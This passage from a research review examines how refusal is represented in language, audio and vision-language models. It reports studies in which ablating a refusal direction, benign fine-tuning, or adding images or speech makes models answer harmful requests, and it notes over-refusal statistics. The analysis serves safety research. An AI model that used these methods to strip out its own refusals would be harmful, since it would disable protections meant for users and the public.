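If harmful and harmless states differed in the same direction across different kinds of request, that would be better evidence that refusal is one-dimensional than a large difference between them, which is inconclusive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is reliable when the differences for individual prompt pairs point the same way and the two groups of states separate clearly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the separation explained almost none of the variation in steering success across 50 behaviors (R² = 0.002). These results partly conflict, but the size of the separation and agreement in direction are different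 properties.

### A fair test of localization

Researchers who describe refusal as sparse and those who describe it as distributed would need to run the same test. They would need to judge whether the model's whole answers give usable help, both on new categories of harmful request and on harmless requests with similar wording. They would also need to repeat the search for the parts of the model involved in refusal, and compare their interventions with control interventions that damage the model by the same amount.

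Researchers could test the single-direction view by fixing the model's activation along the refusal direction to its value on a matched harmless request, at every layer and for every generated token. If the model then answered harmful requests coherently, and refused again when only that component was restored, this would show that refusal of those requests passes through one direction. If the model still refused with the component fixed, there would have to be a second route. In reasoning models, researchers would also have to control the written reasoning, since it can carry the decision outside the residual stream.

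To test whether refusal depends on a few components, researchers could remove more and more of them and plot the refusal rate, once for components selected by a search and once for matched sets of components. In the ten-component example, refusal fails at the fourth removal, whichever components are removed first. If refusal depended on three particular heads, it would fail once those three were removed but continue if others were removed instead.

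Each curve needs a second version with the remaining components frozen at their original outputs. For example, if removing five of the ten components makes the other five write 0.7 each instead of 0.5, the total would be 3.5 and the model would refuse. With those five frozen, the total would be 2.5 and the model would answer. The gap between the two versions measures self-repair. Searching again after removing the first set would show whether another set can take over. Running each set alone on harmful and harmless requests would show whether its output differs between them.

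Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu came close to the first of these tests when they restored a single coordinate in Qwen2.5-7B. A natural next experiment would be to repeat that test on complete answers.

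## Whether refusal moves out of the language model when a modality is added

Adding images or speech to a chat model can change its refusals in two ways. The first is the training effect: the extra training changes the model's weights, which can weaken refusal even of plain-text requests. The second, the input effect, occurs at run time, when a picture or recording shifts the model's activations. This can happen even if the developers did not change the language model's weights.

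Separating the two takes three refusal rates on the same harmful requests:

training effect = R(original model, text) − R(extended model, text)

input effect = R(extended model, text) − R(extended model, speech)

Suppose a language model refuses 95% of a set of requests in text. After it is extended to accept speech, it refuses 80% of them in text and 50% when they are read aloud. The training effect is 15 points (95 to 80) and the input effect is 30 points (80 to 50). Comparing only the first and last rates gives a 45-point drop but doesn't separate the two effects. In a model with a frozen backbone, such as DeSTA2.5, the training effect on text is zero by design.

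Neither number shows which part of the extended model its remaining refusals depend on. These refusals might still depend entirely on the backbone, or they might now depend partly on the front end, for instance if the encoder learned to mark harmful requests before passing them on.

### Ablation at one site at a time

Foo and Lee tested this in five audio models. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from public text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject, such as how incident responders contain malware for a request to write it. A synthetic voice read all of them aloud. At each site in the model, the researchers computed a difference in means from some categories, ablated it at that site alone, and measured the refusal margin on 238 harmful requests from four other categories. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose connector is a projector and whose backbone has 28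 layers, the margin changed as follows:

| Site of ablation | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The intact model had an average margin of 6.85, so ablation at layer 16 removed its lean toward refusal. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. Restoring each request's original coordinate along the layer 16 direction, a single number, recovered 95% of the lost margin. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24.

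The result at the projector is harder to interpret. The front end clearly matters, since the backbone gets all its information about the recording through the projector. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's output to zero, the margin fell by 4.7, though they tested only 16 clips. The near-zero effect of ablation means only that the projector does not pass on what the user said along a single harm direction, or along the 16 they tried. They computed the projector's harm direction from an average over all the audio positions in a clip, so they could have missed a signal confined to a few positions.

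Layer 8 belongs to the backbone, yet ablation there had no more effect than ablating 16 directions at the projector. The table therefore compares early with late processing as much as it compares the front end with the backbone. Ablation at a text model's token embeddings would probably have an equally small effect, even though refusal depends on the text.

Transfer between modalities is better evidence that speech uses the backbone's existing mechanism. Foo and Lee fed the same requests to the backbone as text, bypassing the front end, and computed a second direction at layer 16. With speech input, ablating this text direction reproduced 0.99 of the effect of ablating the speech direction. With text input, ablating the speech direction reproduced 0.73 of the effect of ablating the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they overlap but are not identical.

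Every clip was a word-for-word reading of a text prompt, so the model might transcribe the speech internally and then treat it as text. Shared wording does not explain the whole effect, because the effect on 47 paraphrased clips was still 75% as large as on the originals. An internal transcript would be one way for speech to reach a refusal mechanism that the model learned from text. Whether the model relies on such a transcript would matter more for requests whose harm lies in the sound, such as a threatening tone, which this study did not include.

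### How far the audio result reaches

The figure of 7.10 depends heavily on the harmless requests. Foo and Lee generated these from templates, whereas the harmful ones are phrased as natural commands, so the direction also reflects this difference in phrasing. When they recomputed it with naturally worded harmless requests from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 fell to 1.79. Layer 16 still had the larger effect, since the effect at layer 8 was 0.03. Because the XSTest requests sound dangerous, subtracting them may also remove some of the signal that triggers refusal, so 1.79 could be too low.

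But another control casts doubt on the smaller figure. Foo and Lee computed eight directions from pairs of harmless sets, which have no contrast in harm. Ablating these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, slightly more than the effect with natural prompts. This supports their cautious interpretation of their own direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harm.

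The effect on complete answers also varied between models. The table lists the four models in which Foo and Lee tested directions on new categories of request.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation | Change in margin (layer) | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | −7.10 (16) | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | −5.56 (18) | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | −7.69 (20) | 10% |
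| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | −6.03 (20) | 0% |

In the fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, ablation turned 24% of refusals into harmful answers, but the researchers tested the direction on the same 41 requests they had used to compute it. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral also refused too few harmful requests to pass the study's entry test. Ablation at the connector changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, +0.40 in Ultravox and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5.

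Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 may keep refusing after ablation because they started further from the threshold, which is a simpler explanation than a second refusal mechanism. Ultravox had an average margin of 13.12 before ablation, so a drop of 7.69 would leave it at about 5.4, still firmly on the side of refusal. For DeSTA2.5, the same subtraction gives about 2.2. These figures are rough because the starting margins and the drops come from separate runs. Ablating the direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did in text models, would help decide between the two explanations.

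### Steering with directions from speech and from text

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, tried to make two other audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, refuse more often. They built pairs of spoken requests that differ in only a few words, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They computed two steering directions from the speech. One runs from the average state on harmful requests to the average state on harmless ones. The other runs from harmful requests the model answered to harmful requests it refused. Adding either direction made the models give more harmful answers than without steering.

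They conclude that safety steering is not workable in the space of speech activations and that the signal has to come from text. In a two-dimensional map of Qwen2-Audio's internal states, harmful and harmless text overlap in the early layers and separate later, while harmful and harmless speech are separate from the start. They argue that this leaves no shared region through which steering could move a spoken request.

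But the claim that speech cannot supply a usable direction seems too strong. The first direction points the opposite way from the refusal direction. Adding it makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one, so under the single-direction view it should increase compliance, as it did. If anything, this suggests that the direction computed from speech worked. Only the second direction, from answered to refused, should have increased refusal, and it did not. Foo and Lee also controlled the refusal margin with directions computed from speech, though in different models and mostly without testing complete answers.

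Lin and colleagues had more success with text. They derived a direction from written refusal prompts such as "I cannot assist with that" and removed the part that lies along the main patterns of variation among harmless requests. Steering along the result increased refusal of harmful speech and largely spared harmless speech. However, the comparison changes both the modality and the source of the direction, because the successful direction comes from an instruction to refuse rather than from a contrast between requests. A cleaner test would compute the same contrast from both text and speech.

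They removed the harmless part because instructions alone make the model refuse too much. Without a defense, Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of harmful spoken requests and 21.6% of the harmless requests paired with them. One defensive prompt raised these figures to 90% and 63.6%. d′ fell from about 1.1 to 0.9, and the refusal threshold dropped sharply. The prompt therefore made the model more cautious without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

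### Vision models

Studies of vision-language models also suggest that refusal stays in the language model backbone. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions extracted from text alone carry over to image and video inputs, and that steering with them increased refusal of video jailbreaks in Qwen3-VL by 59.4%. *VLM-Guard* (2025) takes a safety direction from the aligned language model and projects it out of the vision-language model's states, which makes the model handle malicious instructions more safely. Projecting out the refusal direction would make the model less safe, so this must be a different direction, but the result shows that a direction from the language model still affects safety in the vision-language model.

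Steering of this kind shows that the backbone can refuse a request that includes an image, but not that its ordinary refusals work the same way. Ablation gives better evidence on that. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) applied Zhou and colleagues' head search to 100 harmful requests with images that the models normally refused. Ablating the top five heads raised the rate of successful attacks by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The most important heads were in the earlier layers, as Llama 2's top head was in the text study. The same doubt applies here, because the result in the text study depended on how the researchers disabled a head.

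*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) used a narrower intervention in three vision models, blocking only attention from the last token to the text that follows the evidence of a hazard. Blocking this in 20 selected heads shrank the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts much more than blocking it in 20 random heads from the same layers. None of these experiments gives a reason to think that refusal has moved out of the backbone. Whether such heads serve both text and images is a separate question, as is whether adapted and native models differ in this, which Li and colleagues asked.

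### What training on images does to refusal of text

The refusal mechanism can stay in the language model and still deteriorate. To measure this, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted LLaMA-2-Chat 7B to images in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They first filtered unsafe text and images out of the training data, then followed the two-stage recipe of LLaVA, a widely copied vision model. The first stage trains only the connector. The second trains the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages.

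The adapted model became much less safe even without an image. On two sets of harmful text requests, the average share of harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Training caused this rise, since both figures come from text alone. The average was 96.2% on three benchmarks with images, but these contain different requests, so the difference between 54.4% and 96.2% doesn't measure the effect of adding an image.

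General ability did not drop, with an average score of 51.4 before and after on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. Over-refusal also fell, from 68% to 19.6% of the harmless XSTest requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues describe the change as an erosion of safety knowledge, but a model that refuses less of everything may have kept that knowledge and become less inclined to refuse. Part of the change is an improvement, because the original LLaMA-2-Chat refused so many harmless requests.

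They compared the two models' internal states on harmful questions, layer by layer, to find where the damage occurred. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier work had called layers 6 to 14 this model's "safety layers". But similarity tends to fall with depth anyway, because differences from earlier layers accumulate, and comparing whole states cannot show whether the part relevant to refusal has changed.

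Their second test was better. They repeated the adaptation with some of the layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, with images | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped. It prevented about a third of the loss in text refusal, whether the comparison uses the 58.6% in this table or the 54.4% from the main experiment. With Vicuna as the backbone, it prevented about a quarter. So these layers matter more than the others, but most of the damage to text refusal occurred even when they were frozen. Freezing them hardly improved refusal of requests with images, perhaps because the original model had learned to refuse only text.

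Experiments on text models give another reason not to assume that refusal breaks in the safety layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples each with the published safety layers frozen. Llama-2-7b-chat, which had refused at least 99% of harmful requests, then refused at most 10%. When they froze the same number of layers elsewhere, it refused at most 14%.

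The same study also found that the damage can move to later layers. The researchers copied the internal state of the original Llama-3.1-8B into the damaged model, one layer at a time, and refusal returned from layer 15 onward. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training. The model still stopped refusing, and they now had to copy the state at layer 27 or 28 to restore refusal. Freezing may work better when a model is adapted to images, because training on pictures does not directly train the model not to refuse, as training on harmful examples does. In a milder test with five harmful examples, freezing did preserve refusal in some models.

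### Further training on harmless speech

Fine-tuning a model that already accepts speech can also weaken refusal. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three audio models on harmless recordings, mainly spoken factual questions, and tested them on harmful spoken requests. In Kimi-Audio, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after training on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests. Training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%. In the same set of experiments, the share rose at most from 7.7% to 32.1% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.2% to 37.7% in Qwen2.5-Omni.

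The audio encoders stayed frozen, so the loss cannot come from a change in how the models hear. To see what happened inside the backbone, Roh and colleagues subtracted the average state on harmful requests that the original model answered from the average on those it refused. They then measured how far the fine-tuned models' states extended along this direction at layer 26, near the end of the network:

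| Model and training | Projection at layer 26 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, closest 25% of recordings | 34 | 20.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, closest 75% of recordings | 8 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, closest 25% of recordings | 37 | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts of the same recordings | 42 | 16.4% |

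They conclude that fine-tuning suppresses a late refusal circuit and that the models still detect harm. The projections do collapse, but they predict behavior poorly. Audio Flamingo 3 lost 96% of its projection and still gave no harmful answer to two thirds of the requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on transcripts produced more harmful answers than training on speech, yet left a slightly larger projection. The direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also very uncertain, because the model before fine-tuning had answered only one of the 520 requests, so one of the two averages comes from a single example. They neither ablated nor restored the direction, so the evidence is correlational.

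Roh and colleagues also compared training on speech with training on text. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on the closest quarter of the recordings weakened refusal of spoken requests, while training on transcripts of the same recordings lowered the share of harmful answers to 2.1% and kept the projection near its original level. They attribute this difference to the model's connector, which they think places speech in a region of the backbone's input space that safety training never covered. Qwen2.5-Omni, which passes the encoder's output on almost unchanged, did not show this pattern.

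The best evidence that the models still recognize harm comes from adding a system prompt that tells them to refuse harmful requests. One damaged version of each model gave harmful answers to between 24% and 66% of requests without the prompt, and to between 0 and 0.6% of the same requests with it. Since an instruction can revive the refusal mechanism, the mechanism has not disappeared. The experiment would be stronger with a count of the harmless requests that the prompted models refused.

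Roh and colleagues think this split between recognition and refusal is specific to audio models, and suppose that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found the same split in text models (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

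The change appeared at the last token of the template, where the model prepares its answer. In the versions whose refusal had weakened by at least 10 points, the distance between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which had stayed in place. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained probes to recognize long requests. These probes also lost accuracy at that token, so fine-tuning disturbs the token in general, but their drop in accuracy tracked the loss of refusal much less closely.

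The fact that harmfulness remains readable after fine-tuning is less reassuring than it seems, because the information may survive only because it came from pretraining, not from the safety training that fine-tuning disturbs. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, probes on three base models that had never had safety training separated the same requests almost as well as probes on their chat versions did (AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94, against 0.95 to 0.98).

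### One backbone before and after

Few studies compare the same heads, neurons or directions in a backbone before and after a modality is added. Lee, Kim and colleagues had both versions of a model but compared whole states. Foo and Lee computed a direction from text in the finished Qwen2.5-Omni. Its success with speech shows that text and speech share a mechanism in that model, but not that the original language model had the same mechanism. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on each attention head of vision-language models and found many heads that distinguish malicious prompts, but a probe cannot show that refusal depends on a head.

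Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 were both built from Qwen2.5-7B, yet Foo and Lee found that one refused all of the harmful spoken requests and the other refused 68%. How the model was extended evidently matters, but without each model's refusal rate on the same requests in text, we can't tell whether the difference comes from training or from the spoken input.

The layer where ablation works best does not reliably show whether refusal has moved. The most effective single layer was 12 in text experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and 20 in DeSTA2.5, which has a Llama 3.1 backbone. That backbone was frozen while the new modality was added, so the difference must come from the input, the prompts or the way the two studies measured refusal.

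A direct test would add an ablation to the method of Cao and colleagues. Researchers would compute a refusal direction in the original language model, keep it fixed, and ablate it in both the original and extended models on the same text requests, then in the extended model on speech or images. If the old direction still controlled refusal of text, the mechanism would have survived the training. If it controlled refusal for text but not speech, spoken requests would either trigger refusal by another route or fail to trigger it.

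Zhou and colleagues ranked the safety heads in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, and *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* used the same kind of score to rank the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has Vicuna-7b-v1.5 as its backbone. The two rankings used different requests, in text for Vicuna and with images for LLaVA, so a fair comparison would first have to repeat the LLaVA search on text.

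## The view that unsafe images miss a refusal mechanism that still works

Vision-language models often answer a harmful request that includes a picture when they would refuse the same request in words, which is puzzling if refusal stays in the language model. One explanation is that the refusal mechanism still works, but the image moves the language model's internal state to a region where the mechanism does not respond. A repair would then only have to move the state back.

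This view combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the later layers still produce a refusal when they receive the right signal. The second is that the model detects the harm in an unsafe image and fails to refuse only because the right signal doesn't reach those layers. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

### From separate regions to a shift toward "safe"

An early version of this view came from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They tested three models with a Vicuna backbone, mainly on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the picture and to 1.9% without it. With a blank picture, the rate was 56.9%.

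They then plotted the last token's state at the top layer in two dimensions. Inputs with images fell in one region and text-only inputs in another. They concluded that images carry the state out of the region where the backbone learned to refuse, and proposed a correction called CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation):

h* = h(request, image) + α[h(request) − h(request, meaningless image)]

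The term in brackets is the change from removing a meaningless image, and α sets the strength of the correction. Computing this change separately for each request reduced LLaVA's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2% and lowered its scores on two general benchmarks by about two points.

Separate regions show only that the state differs with and without an image, as it would in any model that uses images. The correction is better evidence, but its success on blank pictures is almost guaranteed. If the picture is the meaningless image and α is 1, the two image terms cancel and h* is the text-only state, from which the model usually refuses. In VLSafe, the text also states the harm, so the model didn't have to recognize it in a picture.

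Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, asked which part of the activation shift affects refusal. They replaced each image with a caption that the model wrote itself, so that both versions of a request had similar content, and defined

m = x(request, image) − x(request, caption)

s = mean(harmless text) − mean(harmful text)

Here m is the activation shift, and s is the refusal direction reversed, so it points toward "safe". They split the shift into two perpendicular parts:

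m = (m·s / ‖s‖²)s + rest

The first part changes how safe the request looks, and the rest carries the visual content and other effects of the image. The correction, ShiftDC, subtracts only the first part. For example, if s is (2, 0), the state with the caption is (−3, 1) and the state with the image is (−1, 4), then the shift is (2, 3), and its part along s is (2, 0). Subtracting (2, 0) from the state with the image gives (−3, 4), which keeps the visual content and has the same position along s as the caption.

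In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the first part usually pointed toward "safe". A probe trained on text states was about 90% accurate on text but classified about 70% of harmful image requests as safe. The shift was more closely aligned with s for harmful requests that the models answered (cosine similarity above 0.7) than for those they refused (below 0.2).

However, a probe trained on the image states themselves was only about 65% accurate. If images shifted all states by the same amount, a retrained probe should separate harmful from harmless requests as well as before. The low accuracy suggests that the model did not represent some of the harm, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect.

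The success of ShiftDC does not rule this out, because the corrected state's position along s always comes from the caption. In effect, the method assesses harm from the model's own description of the picture. Its success shows that the backbone responds to harm in text, which was not in doubt.

Zou and colleagues tested their correction, ShiftDC, on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture depicts the harmful subject, spells it out in writing, or does both. Without the correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 49.2% of the text-only versions and 70.5% of those with both a depiction and writing. Pictures without writing did not weaken refusal on average (45.4%), so this model's problem was mainly with harmful words inside an image. ShiftDC lowered the 70.5% to 43.6%.

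The correction has not worked reliably on newer models. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the correction lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 69.6% to 47.1% in InternVL2-8B but raised it from 43.1% to 47.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen's rate rose from 56.7% to 86.5% on requests that are harmful only when text and image are combined. This may be because the correction moves the state toward "safe" when the caption misses the danger.

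### A weaker and later refusal signal

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal across layers. They converted the last token's state at each layer into vocabulary scores, as the model does after its final layer, and measured how closely the scores matched a list of words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The match was strong across the layers for directly worded harmful requests. For jailbreak requests, which approach the same aim indirectly, it was weaker and peaked later, and later still when a generated picture came with the request. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

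They attribute the delay to the extra step of converting an image into something like text. But the signal stayed strong for direct requests even with a picture, so the indirect wording seems to matter at least as much. The method also measures how closely the model's internal state resembles refusal words, so it could miss an earlier layer that represents harm without resembling those words.

The researchers used this signal to build a detector of harmful requests, which reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA-1.6-7B. The harmless examples came from another benchmark, MM-Vet, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the two benchmarks apart. That may help explain why its result seems to conflict with the weak probe results of Zou and colleagues.

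### The refusal boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the strongest version of this view in *MMALIGNER*. They gave four open models 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and a version with an image. Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points when the request came with an image. They also fell by 26.0 points in GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1 in Gemini-3-Flash.

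To find out why, the researchers first located what they call the safety subspace, which has only one dimension. They randomly paired the states of refused harmful text requests with those of harmless ones, subtracted one state in each pair from the other, and took the main direction of these differences. For the later steps they used a form of the refusal direction, the normalized difference in means between the two groups. They measured this direction at the layer where harmful and harmless text differed most, which was layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, 29 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT, 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL and 30 of 40 in Llama 3.2 Vision.

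The researchers took 20 harmless inputs and pushed each input's state along this direction until the model refused. They defined the refusal boundary, τ, as the median distance needed, and estimated one τ for text and another for inputs with images.

They then pushed the states of 50 harmless image requests per model by τ. The models refused 68 to 92% of these requests. They refused at most 8% after a push of the same size in the opposite direction, and at most 18% after one in a perpendicular direction. The researchers conclude that the mechanism learned from text persists when there is an image.

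Finally, they counted how many harmful requests lay inside the boundary without any push:

| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with image | Inside boundary, text | Inside boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

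The share inside the boundary roughly follows the refusal rate, so Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to cross an existing boundary, not a loss of safety capability.

### What pushing a state can show

The push test supports the claim that the output stage still works. When the input includes an image, later layers can still turn a strong signal along this direction into a refusal, while perpendicular pushes of the same size are not enough to cause one.

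But the test doesn't show whether the model can recognize harm, because the requests were harmless and the researchers supplied the signal themselves. Arditi and colleagues had done much the same in text when they made models refuse to list verbs, and those refusals weren't evidence that the models had found anything dangerous in the verbs.

The choice of layer adds to this doubt. In LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, the direction comes from the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded as too close to the output.

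The 68 to 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because τ is defined as the push that gets a typical harmless image request refused, so about half of such requests should turn into refusals. The researchers also estimated τ again for images, so only the direction carries over from text, although their conclusion calls the whole boundary "text-derived".

The table doesn't show why harmful image requests fall outside the boundary. Suppose harmless text lies at 0 along the direction, harmful text lies at 10, and the model refuses above 6. An image could move both kinds of request down by 5 relative to that threshold, to −5 and 5. The model would still separate them as well as before, but harmful requests would fall just below the threshold. Or the image could leave harmless requests at 0 while harmful ones reach only 2, because the model barely detects the harm and has become worse at telling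 the two kinds apart. A large enough push along the direction would restore refusal in both cases.

The plots in Zhang, Li and colleagues and the 65% probes both point at least partly to the second case. In the plots, harmful and harmless requests lie much closer together for images than for text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* also reports evidence of a common shift, since harmful and harmless images separate along a text direction once the component common to all images is removed. But in that study, uncorrected images of both kinds leaned toward refusal, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image makes some models stricter and others looser. Images evidently don't always push the state toward "safe".

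### Whether the models recognized the harm

Zhang, Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that their models might have missed the harmful intent, and made two checks. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compared the two versions of each request and judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent. According to their instructions, however, the judges saw only the text part of the image version, which in this benchmark often just refers to an activity written in the picture. It is unclear how a judge could match such text to the original request, unless it relied on being told in the instructions that one prompt was meant as the counterpart of the other. Even a perfect result would not show whether the tested models recognized the harmful intent.

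In the second check, GPT-5.4-mini compared models' answers to image requests they had not refused with the text versions of those requests. Between 83% and 98% of the answers addressed the request at least partly, and the researchers count all of these as "intent-recognized". LLaVA-NeXT's results (25% full, 68.75% partial and 6.25% off topic) are exact multiples of 1/16, which suggests that GPT-5.4-mini graded only a small sample.

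This check does rule out the explanation that the models could not read the picture. A model that lists steps for installing hidden cameras has understood what the user wants, but it may have treated the request as an ordinary question about home electronics. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) separates these possibilities by judging whether each response withheld help and whether it showed awareness of the danger. A response that helps despite showing awareness counts as "informed compliance", while one that treats the request as ordinary counts as having missed the harm. By that standard, an on-topic answer does not show that the model recognized the harm. A model could also recognize harm without mentioning it, so a judge that reads only the answer cannot determine whether the model missed it.

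Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to harmlessly worded requests that were dangerous because of the picture or its combination with the text. In 37% of cases the model seemed to overlook the dangerous element. In the other 63% it responded to that element without recognizing what it meant for safety. In one case it identified the object in the picture as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. Such an answer would count as recognition under the second check in *MMALIGNER*.

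Attention gave similar results. In the layers where steering most strongly produced refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of images received 3.0% of the attention to images. These shares are not directly comparable, because attention to an image may be spread over many more tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also found some evidence that the models register harm in pictures. When they added the same direction to harmful and harmless image requests at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, just before the layers most closely tied to refusal, the refusal score rose much more for the harmful requests. Since the added vector was identical for every request, the model's state must have differed between the two kinds. That difference might not be harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different benchmarks. The method in *MMALIGNER* could test this with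 better controls. If harmful image requests needed a smaller push toward refusal than harmless ones with matching pictures and wording, the models would have registered part of the harm.

Video models show the gap between describing harmful content and judging it more clearly. In *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), six models labeled the content of harmful videos with an average accuracy of 81 to 96%. When such a video came with a harmless-sounding question, they gave harmful answers in 48.3% of cases and refused in 14.2%. When the question about the same videos was openly harmful, they refused in 53.1% of cases. In all six models, the internal state extended less far along a refusal direction for a harmful video with a harmless question than for a harmful question in text alone. In the two Qwen models, it extended even less far than for the harmless question without the video.

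The researchers then told the models to summarize the visual evidence and take it into account before deciding. Harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The models could evidently describe the danger and refuse, but without this instruction they often did not treat the video as a reason to refuse. The instruction also told them to refuse harmful content, so the drop may partly reflect greater general caution.

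These results fit the finding by Li and colleagues that harmful images rarely trigger refusal when the text is harmless. They also limit the view that unsafe images miss a refusal mechanism that still works. That view is most convincing when the text states the harm and the picture adds nothing, as in VLSafe, because the backbone has already learned to recognize that harm in words. When the harm is in the picture, or arises only from the combination of picture and text, part of the failure seems to happen before the refusal mechanism is involved.

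### Moving harmful states inside the boundary

*MMALIGNER* also tests the view by building a repair on it. The training method, MMAligner, gives each image request a signed distance from the boundary:

δ = (x − x̄)·d − τ

In this formula, x is the request's state, x̄ the average state on harmless image requests, and d the refusal direction of length one. A positive δ means that the request is inside. For harmful image requests, training minimizes

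L = λ₁ log(1 + e^(−δ)) + λ₂ max(0, δ)²

The first term is large while a request is outside the boundary, and it pulls the request in. The second term keeps the request from moving too far, since that could make the output incoherent. Training alternates between this objective and another that keeps the states of harmless image requests close to their original values.

After training on 200 pairs, the four models refused an average of 99.8% of 772 other harmful image requests from MM-SafetyBench. They also refused at least 99.8% of the harmful requests in VLGuard, a benchmark not used in training. Their scores on two tests of image understanding fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%, and they refused fewer than 4% of harmless image requests. On SaLAD, a set of everyday safety situations, the refusal rate rose from 24% to 75%, so the repair works less well on harms that differ more from the training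 examples.

The refusal figures are generous because the judge was told to count cautions, redirections and bare descriptions of the image as refusals. After training, LLaVA-NeXT responded to the hidden-camera request by describing a security camera on a wall. That response withholds the requested instructions, but it fits what *Compositional Unalignment* calls a "blind refusal", with no sign that the model recognized a problem.

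The size of the original drop in refusals is also uncertain. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.6% of the 972 image requests in the diagnosis but 25.4% of the 772 test requests, which came from the same set, so the setup or the scoring must have differed between the two experiments.

The repair also does not prove the diagnosis, because the training data label which image requests are harmful, and the training can change layers before the boundary, where the model might learn to recognize harm that it used to miss. However, the repair needed just 200 pairs, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data reached only 67.3% refusal on MM-SafetyBench. This supports the diagnosis because it suggests that the models already had much of what they needed to refuse, though the two methods also differ in what they train the model to do.

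Zhang, Li and colleagues limit their account to harms that don't exist only in the visual content, which excludes some sexual images. If a language model never learned to refuse a harm in text, it has no refusal of that harm to reactivate.

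## Whether images and text use the same heads and neurons

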